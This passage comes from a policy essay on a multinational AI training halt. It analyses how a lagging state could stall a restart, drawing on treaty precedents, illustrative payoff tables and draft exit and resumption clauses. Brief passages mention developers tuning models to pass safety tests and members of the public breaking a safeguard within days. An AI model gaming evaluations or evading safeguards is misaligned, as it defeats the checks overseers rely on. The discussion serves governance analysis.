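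The United States had meanwhile prepared an alternative. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of June 1980 let the government license American companies to explore and eventually mine the international seabed. Congress described the scheme as interim until a treaty took effect, and barred commercial mining before 1988.

On 29 January 1982, President Reagan said he would support ratifying the Law of the Sea convention if the talks met his objectives. One was that the convention should not contain provisions for "the mandatory transfer of private technology" (Reagan Library, 1982). The talks did not meet his objectives, and on 30 April the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Reagan announced in July that he would not sign. The next year he said the United States would respect the convention's rules on navigation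 and expect others to do the same, so it claimed the navigation rights it wanted without agreeing to transfer technology.

The convention was to take effect a year after its sixtieth ratification, which came in November 1993. Nearly all the ratifications were from developing countries, so the seabed regime was about to start without most of the states that had the money and technology. Governments had already been renegotiating for several years, and in July 1994 they agreed to set aside the compulsory transfer in Article 5 of Annex III (ChanRobles Virtual Law Library). Under Section 5 of the agreement's annex, which the United Nations' *Law of the Sea* (2022) prints beside the original article, the Enterprise and developing states are to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that fails, the International Seabed Authority may ask companies and their governments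 to help, with effective protection for intellectual property.

The Convention took effect on 16 November 1994, with the new agreement already applying provisionally. No company ever transferred technology under Article 5. The developing states had secured a promise of technology in 1982 but lost it before anyone was obliged to fulfil it. A laggard's negotiators could conclude that they should insist on delivery before they consent.

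Removing the compulsion was enough to persuade most of the objecting industrial countries to join, and the convention now has 172 parties. The United States, the most important objector, signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

Since April 2025 the United States has returned to its own permit system. An executive order of 24 April 2025 made American leadership in seabed minerals official policy. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, finalised a rule in January 2026 that consolidates the review of exploration and mining applications, according to its *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*. By the start of July it had issued no commercial mining permits, and the only exploration licences were two that Lockheed Martin has held since 1984.

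The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has gone furthest. NOAA announced in August that its combined application for a licence and a permit complied fully with the information requirements. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The Seabed Authority's council delayed its mining rules again in July (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*).

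The case is fairly good evidence that states without a technology will try to make access to it one condition of their consent to an international regime, and that a leader that objects to compulsion may stay outside. It is a poor guide to how long a leader in AI would tolerate being blocked. Metal prices were too low for most of this period to make nodule mining profitable, so the United States lost little by waiting, whereas a leader in AI could lose a great deal from a year's delay.

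The seabed moratorium also differed legally from a training halt. A majority of states had declared it over the votes of the countries it was meant to restrain, and no single developing state could veto an American mining permit. In a training halt, the leading state would itself have agreed to the limits and the voting rule. The risks of transferring technology differ too. Mining equipment is useful mainly for mining, so a company that sold it would create a competitor in the nickel market. A government that handed over AI weights or chips might strengthen a military rival and spread the danger that the halt was meant to contain.

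### The Montreal Protocol's fund

Payments worked much better under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still stayed out because they wanted money and access to the substitutes. Both had large populations and growing demand for refrigerators, and could have undone much of what other countries achieved.

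In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries pay for. It covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant, for example. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects.

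States received that money for accepting limits, whereas a laggard would be compensated for agreeing to lift them. Every factory the fund converted reduced the use of harmful chemicals, but sending chips in return for a vote would add to the world's capacity to build dangerous AI just as the restrictions were lifted.

The fund also tied payments to costs that engineers could estimate. An AI laggard would instead base its demands on how much the leader stood to lose, so it would ask for more in return for the same vote as the leader grew more impatient. Developing countries had some leverage after joining, because the London amendment recognised that their ability to comply would depend on the promised finance and technology. But withholding compliance would have risked their own funding, and they could not stop other countries from acting.

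A training halt could use the Montreal approach at the start. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, to states that join. *Introducing Plan A* describes a similar offer to countries other than the United States and China. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of future wealth, but hardly any vote. *Introducing Plan A* calls this offer a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, since those countries can do little with AI alone. That may underrate the countries that control parts of the chip supply chain, since they could demand a real vote before joining.

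Providing the benefits at the start would also let the leader ask for something in return before the laggard had a veto to bargain with. The leader could require the laggard to accept a fixed share, or clear terms for a restart. The laggard might still break its word later, but if the benefits came in yearly instalments, as rented compute could, it would lose the next instalment if it blocked a restart in breach of those terms.

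## What a blocked leader does

A leader that cannot get its restart approved has four choices. It can wait, offer a capability transfer in exchange for consent, leave the halt, or defect by training above the limit while remaining a member. The laggard's calculations so far have assumed that the leader stays in the halt, but how much the laggard can gain from its veto depends on which of these the leader would choose.

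### Exit in the worked example

Suppose the leader in the running example can also exit immediately. If it does, training resumes without agreed safeguards, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 90% to 80%. The leader's share of the gains rises from 70% to 72.5%, because it restarts when it is ready and the laggard may not be. Like the rest of the example, these numbers are invented.

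| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed restart now | 63.0 | 27.0 |
| Agreed restart in a year | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| Leader exits now | 58.0 | 22.0 |

The leader would rather leave than wait a year, so a laggard that objects gets 22.0 instead of the 30.0 it hoped for. Consenting gives it 27.0, which is better than objecting even without a transfer. If the leader's only alternative were to wait, it would pay up to 7.4 for consent, and the laggard would accept no less than 3.0. Because the leader can leave, it would pay at most 5.0, and the laggard would give up as much as 5.0 to keep it from leaving. If they split the benefit of an agreed restart equally, neither pays anything.

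The threat to leave works only if the leader would rather leave than wait. If leaving were worth 50 to the leader, the laggard could ignore the threat, because the leader would hurt itself by carrying it out. With these shares, the threat is credible only if the leader puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe after leaving above about 77%. The threat is hardly credible from a leader that is very afraid of an uncontrolled race, but it should become more credible as safety research succeeds.

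Even if the leader can credibly threaten to exit, the laggard can still delay the restart somewhat. An agreed restart in eight months would still be worth 58.0 to the leader, so the leader would accept any shorter delay. The laggard would gain from the wait, since a restart in eight months is worth 29.0 to it. It might do best to ask for another round of tests, then consent to the restart just before the leader would exit.

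The laggard would have to guess when the leader would leave the halt. It does better to block a restart for a year if it thinks the chance of the leader leaving is below 37.5%. A laggard that estimated the chance at 30% would therefore block. If its estimate was right, the halt would have a 30% chance of collapsing, even though both governments would have preferred an agreed restart.

### Why a shrinking lead favours leaving early

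Leaving the halt becomes less valuable to the leader as the laggard catches up. If the leader waits a year, its share after leaving would be 67.5% instead of 72.5%. Even if the chance of avoiding catastrophe had improved by 3%, leaving then would be worth only 51.3 in today's terms. A leader that expects another refusal next year should therefore leave now.

This also makes the laggard's promises hard to rely on. Suppose the laggard asks for eight months and promises to consent after that. If it breaks the promise and the leader then leaves, the leader gets 53.5, compared with 58.0 if it had left at the start. The laggard will be in a stronger position after eight months, so the leader would want something firmer than a promise.

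Early in a halt, safety research gives the leader a reason to stay, because the largest safety gains are likely to come first and the leader would miss most of them by leaving. The leader is probably most tempted to leave once those gains have slowed but its lead is still large.

A leader that no longer has the best models may still have the most compute, which would give it a reason to leave the halt. But if the authorities in Taiwan and the Netherlands kept supporting the halt and cut off its supplies of chips and chipmaking machines, leaving would benefit it much less.

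### Gan's agreement game

A leader could also stay in the halt and train in secret. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman says the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that complying is the better choice. Gan works out what that would take in a game where two countries each choose to pause or advance.

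| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| One advances and the other keeps waiting | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

Gan builds these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control of advanced AI another 4, which the two split evenly in expectation if they both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. All these values are illustrative and not based on measurements.

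Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing regardless of what the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers a breach in time will restart its own training, which gives it 1.0 instead of 0.6. The cheater then also gets 1.0, instead of 3.2. With these payoffs, a country gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%.

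The monitoring needed to deter cheating must also cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. That gain is 1.5 compared with a race, so neither country will spend more than that on inspections.

At the start of the pause, inspectors have twelve months to find a secret project before the laggard catches up, and adequate monitoring costs each country about 0.86. As compute grows, a secret project would catch up sooner, so inspectors have to work faster and the cost rises. The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than pay for inspections.

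If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained through month 31.8. After that the game no longer applies, because the 36-month pause would end before a cheating country could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation can never be sustained. If a country needs one month to restart after discovering a breach, cooperation can be sustained only through month 14.8, rather than 18.9. The five-year pause in Plan A is longer than any of these periods, so it would need cheaper monitoring or larger gains from cooperation than Gan assumes.

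In this game, monitoring just strong enough to make cheating unattractive would still miss about 68% of attempts until it was too late. Both countries may also still race, since each does best to cheat if it expects the other to.

### What the game implies for a blocked restart

The game models a secret advance during a pause that ends on a fixed date. No player can veto lifting the pause, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of when a blocked leader would leave.

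The comparison behind the test still applies, because a leader will keep supporting a halt only while the halt is worth more to it than its collapse. The halt is worth less to a leader that expects a laggard to block. Gan doesn't consider this case, but the same formulas can be used to check it. If the prospect of a long dispute cut the leader's payoff from a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.2, the leader would be more tempted to cheat and willing to pay less for inspections. No level of monitoring would then be both strong enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for the leader to accept, even on the first day.

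Gan also finds that cooperation is harder to sustain between equals. If both countries have the same capability and compute, and a twelve-month lead would be decisive, cooperation can be sustained only through month 12.4. If a six-month lead would be decisive, it can never be sustained at the standard monitoring cost. A laggard that prolongs a ceiling halt to catch up may therefore make the halt harder to sustain.

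Fear of a race weakens the leader's threat here, as it does in the exit example. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the takeoff scenario, in which a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research. At the standard monitoring cost, cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

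### Exit terms in the two draft designs

Article XV of MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, lets a party withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, it must place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The aim is to leave a withdrawing state unable to train or run dangerous AI.

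Article XII would still apply to a state that had left the agreement. It allows parties to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes, against any state trying to build superintelligence. These actions must be proportionate and a last resort, but the other parties agree not to treat them as aggression. A former member that resumed large-scale training would be an obvious target.

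Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because if one state left to race, others could follow. They concede that these are hard to build, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They also list stronger options that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or put key infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate it.

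On these terms, lawful exit is nearly useless to a leader that wants to train, because it would lose the chips it wanted to train on. A laggard on the Council could therefore block a restart without much fear that the leader would withdraw under Article XV, though it might still worry that the leader would ignore the article. Strikes on American or Chinese data centres would risk nuclear war, so a superpower might doubt that anyone would carry them out.

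Finke proposes that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, even in extraordinary events, and that they not have to surrender chips. The four-month figure addresses a different concern, that a state outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to draw level and start building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. In a study Finke cites, a little over a quarter of 86 international agreements had shorter notice periods.

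In the running example, what a laggard can get away with depends heavily on the length of notice. The table assumes that the leader keeps its chips, and that the leader stays halted and the laggard keeps catching up until the notice runs out.

| Notice period | Exit is worth to leader | Exit is worth to laggard | Longest delay the leader would tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 22.0 | 8 months |
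| 4 months | 55.7 | 22.9 | 12 months |
| 12 months | 51.3 | 24.7 | 19 months |
| 24 months | 45.2 | 27.1 | 31 months |

If the leader must give two years' notice before leaving the halt, its threat to leave no longer puts pressure on the laggard, because the laggard would do slightly better if the leader gave notice than if the laggard agreed to a restart today.

A leader could get around a long notice period by giving notice when it first proposes a restart, before any dispute begins, and withdrawing the notice if the laggard consents. Article 68 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a state to revoke a notice at any time before it takes effect. MIRI's terms discourage this, because the leader would have to start giving up its chips during the 12-month notice period.

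### Leaving without an exit clause

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Finke points to disputes over how states have used such clauses and to the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which no party could leave for about 14 years.

Leaving out a withdrawal clause would help a laggard that wanted to block the restart. Without one, Article 56 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice. Otherwise, a state needs the consent of all the other parties to leave, so the laggard would hold a veto over withdrawal as well as over the restart.

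The Convention offers two other routes, but neither fits a blocked leader well. Under Article 60, a state may suspend or end a treaty after another party commits a material breach. That would help a leader whose rival had trained in secret, but a laggard that votes no under a consensus rule is using a right the treaty gives it. The leader would have to show that the objection was a violation, which is hard if the treaty doesn't require members to give reasons.

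Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, their consent rested on the old circumstances, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A leader who argues that researchers have solved the safety problem would struggle to meet the first condition, because everyone who signs a temporary halt foresees that possibility. Finke thinks the article would most likely apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

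The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it, though American officials regard many of its provisions as customary law. No court could force the country to stay in a halt, so the rules mainly affect how other governments would see its departure and how many of them would help to punish it.

### The exit clause in the Antarctic mining ban

Negotiators of an environmental agreement for Antarctica faced a similar problem in 1991. They wanted a long ban on mining. Their April draft would have allowed the ban to be lifted only if every state with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty agreed, and the United States objected to this procedure.

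In June 1991 the American delegation held up the signing of a treaty to protect Antarctica, although the other 25 voting members were ready to sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*. A British minister told Parliament that the Americans wanted more time to consider the amendment procedure for a minerals ban (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 June 1991 vol 193 cc984-6*). On 3 July President Bush endorsed the restrictions on mining and announced that the United States would sign (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). By then the negotiators had a new proposal for how states could lift the restrictions.

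Article 25 of the final text of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) gives states that want to mine in Antarctica a way to seek a change to the mining ban. From 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any consultative party can call a review conference. The conference can adopt a change to the ban if a majority of all parties agree, including three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. The change must include binding rules on mining, and it takes effect only after three quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991.

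Each of those 26 states can therefore veto a change by refusing to ratify it. But if an adopted change has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the protocol, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. A state that blocks a widely supported change risks losing the members that wanted it, along with any control over how they mine.

Unlike an ordinary withdrawal clause, the Antarctic clause doesn't help a state that is alone in wanting the ban lifted, because that state must first persuade a large majority. A training halt could have a similar clause that lets any member leave on short notice if seven of nine council members voted for a restart and one still blocked it six months later. The Antarctic clause's three-year wait and two-year notice period would be far too long, since the laggard in the example needs only four years to catch up.

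The Antarctic clause shows that a government that feared being locked in could hold out for a conditional exit, and that 25 others would accept one to get its signature. It offers no evidence of how blocking states would respond, because nobody can use it for another two decades and few companies have wanted to mine there.

### The American departure from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The closest precedent for a blocked leader is probably the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Like MIRI's draft, it had no end date, could be changed only if its two main parties agreed, and let a country withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Withdrawal required six months' notice.

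By the late 1990s the United States wanted to build a national missile defence that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. The Clinton administration asked Russia to agree to amendments, and Russia refused. The Bush administration also failed to reach a deal, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 and left the treaty in June 2002. Finke recounts that Bush cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, and how the world had changed since the Soviet collapse.

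The United States suffered little at first from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, but in May 2002 he signed a new treaty with George W. Bush on cutting nuclear warheads. Russia then said it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier arms agreement that had never taken effect. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and described them as a response to American missile defences.

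This is good evidence that a technological leader will use an easy exit when the other party refuses to change the terms. Japan did much the same when it left the whaling commission after losing its last vote. But Russia was defending its nuclear deterrent, not stalling until it could build its own missile defences. The United States also did not believe that leaving might lead to human extinction, whereas many signatories of a training halt presumably would.

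### How hard should it be to leave?

A halt is fragile if states can easily leave it. If the leader leaves, the laggard has little reason to stay, and other states may follow. Governments that expect this will prepare for the collapse by building data centres and keeping their research teams together, which makes the others more nervous.

A more serious objection is that the threat of exit works equally well against honest doubts and stalling. Suppose the laggard in the example sincerely believes that a restart today has only a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that an uncontrolled restart after the leader's exit has a 60% chance. Consent is worth 21.0 to the laggard and the leader's exit is worth 16.5, so it consents to a restart that it considers reckless. In effect, the leader alone decides when the halt ends, and a second veto no longer protects against an unsafe restart.

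Making exit harder has the opposite problem, because it lets the laggard ask for more. If the leader in the example cannot leave and the laggard can block for four years, the leader would give up as much as 26.7, instead of 5.0, to get a restart now. A leader that foresees this may decline to sign, as the United States did with the seabed regime.

A leader that has already signed may cheat by training in secret. Suppose secret training would be worth 66 to the leader if it succeeded and 48 if inspectors discovered it and the others began to race. If the leader can exit freely, and exit is worth 58, it has reason to cheat only when the chance of discovery is below 44%. If it cannot exit and faces a four-year block worth 36.3, it does better to cheat even when discovery is certain. If sabotage or strikes would reduce the 48 to 20, the blocked leader would still cheat when the chance of discovery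 is below 65%. Finke argues more generally that a signatory is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty.

Under Article X of MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so a leader or laggard with a seat could veto an inspection of its own sites. A large secret project would still be risky, because each superpower would have its own intelligence services and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers.

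Easy exit doesn't reliably prevent cheating either. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Russian intermediate-range missiles allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. Putin publicly complained about it in 2007, but Russia stayed in and, according to the United States and its NATO allies, developed a forbidden missile. Russia denied this, and the United States left in 2019. A state that cheats successfully keeps its rival bound by the agreement, an advantage it would lose by withdrawing.

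If a leader could withdraw on short notice without surrendering its chips, a laggard could delay it by only about a year in the example, but the leader could also override sincere objections. MIRI's terms protect those objections but also allow stalling, which nothing else in the draft limits. For a council of nine, an exit right on the Antarctic model looks better than either option, because a leader could use it only after most of the other members had accepted its evidence. It would not help in a council of two, because the leader would need the laggard's vote.

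## Resumption criteria that reduce the gain from delay

Treaties usually specify how one state can leave, but none of the nine that Finke surveyed specifies how to tell when the treaty has achieved its purpose and should end for everyone. If a training halt agreement had the same gap, a laggard that wanted to prolong the halt after the danger had passed could object to a restart without showing that anything was still unsafe.

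Resumption criteria limit the grounds on which a state can object to restarting training. Whether they also keep a laggard from gaining by stalling depends on who applies them, how long an objection delays the restart, and what the laggard can do in the meantime.

### Finke's seven types of condition

Finke expects a halt to end through a series of increases in the training limit and uses four standards to rate seven types of condition for allowing them. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have fallen, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell that the condition holds. The other two standards are how much sovereignty a condition leaves to states and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent for it.

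| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A right to withdraw after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
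| Leaving the conditions for later | – | High | – | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. The last row has two blanks because accuracy and verifiability depend on what the parties eventually write. All the ratings are Finke's judgments. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

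Resumption criteria that track danger more accurately tend to be harder to verify. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds a related trade-off among rules for a single AI lab. Rules that fix how the lab divides its compute also fix the dates of its progress but let the risk vary, while a cap on risk lets the delay vary. In a halt, the criteria that track danger best are therefore also the ones a laggard can most easily use to prolong it.

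### What each design feature does to the value of waiting

In the running example, an agreed restart is worth 27.0 to the laggard today and 30.0 in a year. If an objection delays the restart by a year, the laggard gains 3.0 and the leader loses 7.4.

If the parties agree at the outset on a closed list of criteria for resuming training, a state can object only by showing that one of the criteria is unmet. A technical body is a better choice to judge objections than a council of rivals. If that body wrongly upholds one in five baseless objections, a baseless objection is worth 0.2 × 3.0, or 0.6, to the laggard.

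That is a large reduction, but the laggard still has nothing to lose by trying. A penalty for failed objections, such as losing an instalment of rented compute, would change this. With the same odds, a laggard would expect to lose by making a baseless objection if the penalty exceeded 0.75. The penalty might also deter honest objections, but a state with serious doubts has more to gain from waiting. Suppose a laggard sincerely puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at only 70% today, but accepts the example's figure of about 93% for next year. A restart is then worth 21.0 to it now and 30.0 in a year, so it would gain 9.0 from waiting and would still object if the penalty were as high as 2.0. A penalty of about 1 would deter stalling without deterring this state, though it might deter one with milder doubts.

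In MIRI's draft, the Coalition Technical Body could certify that the resumption criteria have been met. Article XIII lets it test models that developers train within the limits and use the results to judge whether the limits need changing. But either member of the Executive Council can veto a change regardless of the results.

Deadlines reduce the gain by shortening the delay. If an objector must give its reasons at once and the technical body must rule within two months, a successful objection that lasts only those two months is worth about 0.5 to the laggard instead of 3.0. The objector would also have to raise all its objections at the same time, since six in a row would again add up to a year. Scher and colleagues' draft gives a party whose compliance is questioned 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it, but it sets no deadline for answering a proposal to raise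 the training limit.

A closed list of criteria helps little if one of them concerns the laggard's own position. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might want "geopolitical destabilization" dealt with before lifting the restrictions. A laggard could plausibly argue that a restart would be destabilising as long as it was far behind. In the example, that would let it block a restart for the four years it takes to catch up.

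Relative position affects safety, because a state that fears domination might sabotage a rival's data centres or start a war. But making parity a condition of the restart rewards the laggard for delay, though only until it catches up, and the leader loses out. The parties could instead agree, when they sign, to guarantee each state a share of the gains from AI, which would address the same fear without giving anyone a reason to wait.

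Limits on what a laggard may build up during the halt directly reduce its gain from delay. In the example, the laggard's share grows by five percentage points a year. If limits held that growth below about 1.5 points, with everything else unchanged, the laggard would no longer want delay. The agreement can therefore let it catch up slowly.

The limits would have to cover computing power as well as training, because compute can keep growing during a halt. Gan's paper on risk ceilings shows that if compute doubles every six months, a lab that pauses for a year can afterwards repeat its original full-speed development with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It could use the rest for safety research, but it could also develop much faster than it had planned.

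A limit on compute growth that looks even-handed can give the laggard a new reason to prolong the halt. If a leader with nine units of compute and a laggard with one may each add one unit a year, the ratio falls to three to one in three years. Letting both grow by the same percentage avoids this. But a laggard may well refuse to sign an agreement that fixes the ratio at nine to one.

Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic option of dismantling existing chips and the industry that makes them. A state might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity to train dangerous AI. They decided to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI.

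The features also reinforce one another. If the technical body upholds one in five baseless objections and each upheld objection delays resumption by two months, objecting is worth about 0.1 to the laggard, and even a token penalty would outweigh that.

### Raising the limit in five steps

A council could also end the halt gradually. Five fourfold increases would take MIRI's limit from 10^24 to about 10^27 FLOP. In the example, the first increase would come now and the others at six-month intervals, and each would make a fifth of the gains available. The two states would divide each fifth according to their relative positions that day, with the laggard still gaining five percentage points a year. The example ignores the possibility that a catastrophe at an early step would destroy the later gains too.

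If every step happens on time, the plan is worth 55.8 to the leader and 29.9 to the laggard. A full restart after a year's delay is worth almost the same, 55.6 and 30.0, because the average step in the plan comes a year from now. The plan therefore gives the laggard nearly everything it could have won by blocking a full restart for a year. This is a real loss for the leader, but it might accept that loss if the steps made the restart safer or if it expected a longer block otherwise.

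The next table shows what happens if the laggard blocks the first vote for six months.

| What the laggard blocks | Gain to laggard | Loss to leader |
|---|---|---|
| A single full restart | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| The first of five steps, and all later steps move back six months | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| The first of five steps, and later steps keep their dates | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Dividing the restart into steps hardly lowers the stakes of the first vote, because blocking the first step delays all the later ones. The stakes fall only if the later steps keep their scheduled dates when an earlier one is blocked. Even then, a laggard that blocked each step for six months would gain 1.3 in total, but it would have to justify five separate objections and could face a penalty for each.

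Keeping the later dates despite a delay reduces safety. If the first step is six months late, the council has to decide at month six on a sixteenfold increase instead of a fourfold one. A safer version would keep the later dates only if the technical body found the objection baseless.

Advancing in small steps is not automatically safer. Gan distinguishes two dangers. The danger from using a model of a given capability adds up month by month, while the danger from advancing to a stronger model depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. Spreading an advance over two years adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless researchers learn something between steps that makes the next one safer.

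The criteria for each step also need to bind both sides. In Gan's paper on agreements, a monthly cap on risk that applied only to the leader lowered the leader's own risk but raised the world's. The cap slowed the leader mainly towards the end, when AI was very capable, which let an unrestrained laggard catch up. The common ceiling in *Introducing Plan A* avoids this problem.

### "Broad scientific consensus" and other vague tests

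The best-known resumption criteria for AI are also among the vaguest. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, released its Statement on Superintelligence. More than 800 experts and public figures had signed it, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The one-sentence statement, reproduced in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and "strong public buy-in".

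If a treaty used these words, a government could keep objecting almost indefinitely. It could always find scientists who disagreed, and the wording sets no limit on how many dissenters are too many. "Public buy-in" is even easier to withhold, since a government that controls the media can influence whether its public approves. Hardin reports that the institute's poll found 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, but an American poll wouldn't show what the Chinese public thinks.

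*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects early reactions to the statement. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, would have kept quiet if the signatories had called for a permanent ban. He worried instead about a ban until superintelligence is proven safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball. One reader asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met such conditions.

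Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people could rightly demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a public statement, and thezvi, who signed it, also thought its purpose was to show how many people opposed a rush to superintelligence. But laws against child labour eventually had to specify an age. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to put the prohibition into practice. They give numbers for the training limits but not for the conditions that would end them.

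Ball's worry also suggests that a halt could block the evidence needed to lift it. This would happen if researchers had to experiment with systems close to superintelligence to show that it could be controlled. PauseAI, a campaign group, accepts that a halt might be permanent, and wants no training of such systems if the alignment problem turns out to be unsolvable. If nobody could meet the condition for lifting a halt, a laggard would not need a veto to prolong it.

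### How interested states could manipulate the criteria

Handing a vague question to experts helps only if the states don't control the experts. Finke suggests that the signatories could appoint a council of AI safety experts and raise the limit when the council approves. If approval required 80% of a council of twenty, five members could block it, and a laggard that appointed five would regain its veto. Requiring both sides to approve each member would prevent this, but either side could then delay the appointments. The states would do better to agree on the members, and on how to replace them, before anyone knew how those members would vote on a restart.

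How easily an expert can dishonestly prolong the halt also depends on what the experts are asked. Finke considers asking them for the overall probability of catastrophe over the next 25 years or so. Honest experts can differ on that number by a factor of ten, so an expert who wanted to prolong the halt could exaggerate the risk without standing out. The alternative is a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, that researchers would have to solve before training resumes. It would be harder for an expert to reject a valid solution without giving a reason that others could check, but researchers would first have to agree on the right problems.

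A condition that no serious AI incidents occur is easy to check but also easy to sabotage. Finke points out that someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose. If the council required a year without one, a single staged cyberattack each year would be enough to block resumption. Investigators would struggle to distinguish it from other incidents, since a database Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. The parties could make staging harder by counting only incidents in which a model escaped its developers' control, but that would exclude misuse, which is one of the dangers the halt is meant to address.

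Even a genuinely clean safety record is weak evidence for restarting training, because it shows that people can live safely with today's models but reveals little about stronger ones.

The leader can manipulate criteria as well. A developer that knows the test can tune its system to pass without making it much safer, as Volkswagen did with the emissions of its diesel cars. Finke describes a safeguard against harmful outputs that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours in total. No tester got past it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A leader that could choose between the two tests would prefer the first.

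Tests that outsiders design and keep secret are harder to prepare for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities have a more basic weakness in that they cannot reveal failures nobody has thought to look for. It proposes using a broad set of capability tests only to adjust the limit on compute, with a large safety margin. When a model reached a given score with less compute than before, an expert panel could tighten the limit. This would keep the limit from becoming too permissive as algorithms improve, but it doesn't determine when to raise it.

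A laggard is right to be suspicious of a leader that passes a test. The technical body can't dismiss an objection merely because the objector would benefit from delay, so it has to be able to repeat the test.

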